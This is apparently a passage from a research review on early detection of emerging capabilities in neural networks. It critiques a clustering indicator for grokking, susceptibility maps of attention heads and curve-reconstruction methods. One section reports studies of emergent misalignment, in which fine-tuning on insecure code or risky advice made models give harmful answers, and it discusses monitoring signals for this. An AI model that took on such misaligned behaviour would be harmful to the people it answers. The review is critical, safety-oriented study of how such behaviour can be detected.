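Physics suggests that the answer differs between transitions. When something disturbs a system near a stable state, the disturbance shrinks as e^(−kt), where t is time and k is the curvature of the valley that holds the system in place. Before a gradual transition, the valley flattens. If k falls from 1 to 0.01, the system takes 100 times as long to recover, and random fluctuations grow. An observer can measure both effects before the transition.

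In an abrupt transition, the system jumps from one valley to another, and neither has to flatten first. The switch in the free-energy example is abrupt in this sense because it is between two separate solutions. Neural networks in training are not physical systems near equilibrium, so this is only an analogy. But if some capabilities arrive through such jumps, a measure based on flattening or growing fluctuations would not detect them.

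### An indicator that changed in every run

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes an indicator for gradual transitions. It requires no labels or knowledge of the mechanism. A simple clustering model runs alongside the network and describes its activations as a set of round clusters, without influencing training. All the clusters have the same precision β, and a higher β means smaller clusters.

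At first the clouds share one centre. If they are wide enough to cover the activations, the clustering model gains nothing by moving them apart. Once they are too narrow, it fits better with separate centres. The critical precision is

β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations in any direction)

If the largest variance is 4, the clouds tend to separate once β exceeds 0.25. According to Yang, the network's representation first allows a division into concepts when β/β_c passes 1.

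Yang tested the indicator on modular addition, with three seeds per setting.

| Setting | Indicator passes 1 (step) | Network groks (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus 97, weight decay 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 |
| Modulus 113, weight decay 1.0 | 39 | 6,600 |
| Modulus 97, weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,000 |
| Modulus 97, weight decay 1.0, half of all pairs used for training | 54 | 1,250 |
| Modulus 97, no weight decay | 36 | Never, in 50,000 steps |

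The indicator passed 1 within 60 steps in all 15 runs, including the three that never grokked. Those three also ended with the highest values. In the settings that led to grokking, the network took between 23 and about 1,050 times as many steps to grok as the indicator took to pass 1. The crossing may reflect the clustering model as much as the network, because the clouds start out wide and the model narrows them as it fits.

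Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when a network becomes able to grok, and argues that weight decay then determines how long grokking takes. Yang also argues that the indicator and the strength of weight decay together forecast whether and roughly when grokking will happen. But the crossing came at about the same step whether or not the network grokked, so the forecast depends entirely on weight decay, which developers choose before training begins. Across six strengths of weight decay, the time to grokking was roughly proportional to the strength raised to the power −1.23.

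Another of Yang's measures, roughly the inverse of Golwala's class-separation ratio, did change when the networks grokked. It fell by a factor of about 10,000 over a few hundred steps, but only at about the same time as test accuracy rose.

In a language model, the indicator showed no crossing to detect. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M that Yang examined, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, so a new clustering model starts above the threshold. Yang therefore froze the language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. (A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, much as a crosscoder does, but from a single checkpoint.)

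The "feature lottery" in the title refers to a result about these dictionary features. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech. After 5 per cent of the autoencoder's training, the scores already had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the final ones. The top tenth of features at that stage reached an average final score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. This shows that some features' roles are partly settled early. But the language model itself was not being trained, so the result is not evidence about when a model acquires capabilities. Ranking the features also required part-of-speech labels.

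In an experiment on image networks, the indicator changed before a measure of performance did. Yang trained one network with the normal recipe and others with altered recipes. In two of the altered runs, the indicator differed from the normal run's by epoch 2, while clustering accuracy diverged only by epoch 10. One finished at about 25 per cent accuracy and the other at about 70 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the normal run. An observer at epoch 2 would have noticed a difference without knowing whether the network would do worse or better.

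The eight-epoch lead is tentative because Yang ran each recipe only once and chose the thresholds afterwards. The comparison also requires a normal run, which the developers of a new model would not have. Because Yang changed the recipes deliberately, the indicator may have been responding to those changes, as Howe's label-free spectral measure largely did.

### A structure for counting spaces

An internal structure that nobody had sought appears in Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They studied the same two-layer language model as Hoogland's team and measured how each of its 16 attention heads contributes to predicting each token. For one head and one token, they calculated

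susceptibility = −Cov(overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

where the covariance is taken over small random changes to that head's weights. A negative value means that changes that make the model worse overall tend to make it worse still on this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Each token in its context thus gets 16 numbers. The team used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to map the tokens at four points in training.

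On the map of the finished model, a group of spaces that followed other spaces stuck out from the rest like a fin, and those further out generally came after longer runs of spaces. The researchers conclude that the model has developed a way to distinguish and count spaces, possibly spread across many heads, but they do not know how it works. The overall maps looked much alike in all four seeds.

The average susceptibility for spacing tokens began to change around step 1,000, and a separate cluster was visible by step 9,000. The main text doesn't report how well the model predicted spaces over the same period, so these dates don't show whether the internal change came first, or by how much. A simple test would have been to plot the loss on a space that follows one, ten or fifty others. That loss might have changed just as early, because susceptibilities are calculated from losses on those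 tokens.

The discovery also relied partly on prior guesses. Wang and colleagues had sorted tokens into eight types, including spacing, before they made the maps. The colouring made the fin easy to see. They then divided the spacing tokens by the number of spaces before them and found what the tokens in the fin had in common. If the structure had cut across all eight types, they might not have noticed it.

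The induction circuit gives some idea of how early this method can detect a structure. Susceptibilities for repeated pairs of tokens began to rise slowly around step 2,000, at about the same time as the composition scores for the circuit's heads, but most of the improvement in in-context learning came after step 8,500. Computing these susceptibilities requires a list of repeated pairs but no knowledge of the circuit. Someone who saw the slow rise at step 2,000 would have known that the model was beginning to treat repeated pairs differently, which is close to identifying what was forming, but not how much the model would improve or when.

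### A surprise during fine-tuning

Researchers did not expect emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while models in matched control conditions did not. This behaviour is more a tendency than a skill, but developers would want warning of it.

Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect with a very small adapter, a set of added weights that can change the model's activations along only one direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner's group found a sharp transition between the aligned and misaligned states. This internal transition links the adapter to the behaviour, but it provides a warning only if it comes before the behaviour, and Rao and colleagues do not say that it did.

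Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. To look for an internal turn, they compared the adapter's weights v at each step with the weights five steps earlier and five steps later:

turn = cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. An observer can calculate it after waiting only five steps, without knowing what the model is learning.

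To measure behaviour, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model score the answers. In the first phase, the rate of misaligned answers rose soon after the risky training began, and the turn score spiked around step 200, so the internal signal did not clearly come first. In the second phase, misaligned answers became much rarer after about 40 safe examples, but the turn score had no comparable spike, so an observer relying on one would have missed the change.

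The behaviour also depended, unexpectedly, on the length of the answers in the data. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid return to safe behaviour disappeared, and further risky training could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the reported internal transitions do not consistently correlate with misaligned behaviour.

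The behavioural measure makes it hard to tell whether an internal change came shortly before the change in behaviour. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so the average scores might have started to change before the number of misaligned answers did.

Researchers later found a "toxic persona" feature that, according to Rao and colleagues, is the strongest predictor of emergent misalignment. Developers could monitor this feature in future training runs, but they know to look for it only because someone had already seen the misalignment in a model's outputs.

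### Predicting scores on tasks without running them

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closest to determining what a model can do without testing it. The paper defines 53 simple tasks, such as translating a word or putting it in capitals, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together, such as translating a French word into English and then putting it in capitals. It tracks accuracy on these tasks through the training of nine models and tests whether the learning curves of 26 composite tasks can be reconstructed from the curves of other tasks.

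The predicted accuracy on a held-out task at training step t is

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the model's accuracies on the other tasks at the same step. The weights w depend on how similar the tasks' function vectors are. Across models, the average squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. For the French example in one seven-billion-parameter model, the squared correlation was 0.99.

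The formula reconstructs the held-out score impressively well but does not forecast it. It estimates the score at step t from the other tasks' scores at the same step. To predict the held-out score at step t + 1, an observer would first have to predict the other tasks' scores at that step.

The function vectors are a further obstacle because they were calculated only from prompts that the model answered correctly. A task that the model always gets wrong has no such vector. The method can save someone from evaluating a task at every checkpoint, but only if the model has sometimes succeeded at that task.

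It also wasn't tested on predicting whether a capability will arrive at all. The analysis excluded tasks whose accuracy hardly changed during training. These were mostly composites that involve spelling a word backwards, where accuracy usually stayed at zero. Excluding them made sense for comparing the shapes of curves, but a warning system would have to distinguish tasks like these from the ones models later learn.

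The squared correlation makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are, since it ignores errors in level. A predicted curve that was 20 points too high throughout would still score 1. When the predictions were based only on simple tasks, the average error increased for every model. For Pythia-410M, it rose from 20 points to 30, even though the squared correlation improved slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72. A model's performance on the parts of a task was therefore a poor guide to how well it could combine them.

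A model's outputs alone can give some warning of a new capability. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it was made from, so success on the parts is a reason to start testing the combination. In the other 22, the composite task emerged before at least one of its parts, so someone who waited for both parts would have started testing too late. Testing also requires someone to think of the combination and write prompts for it.
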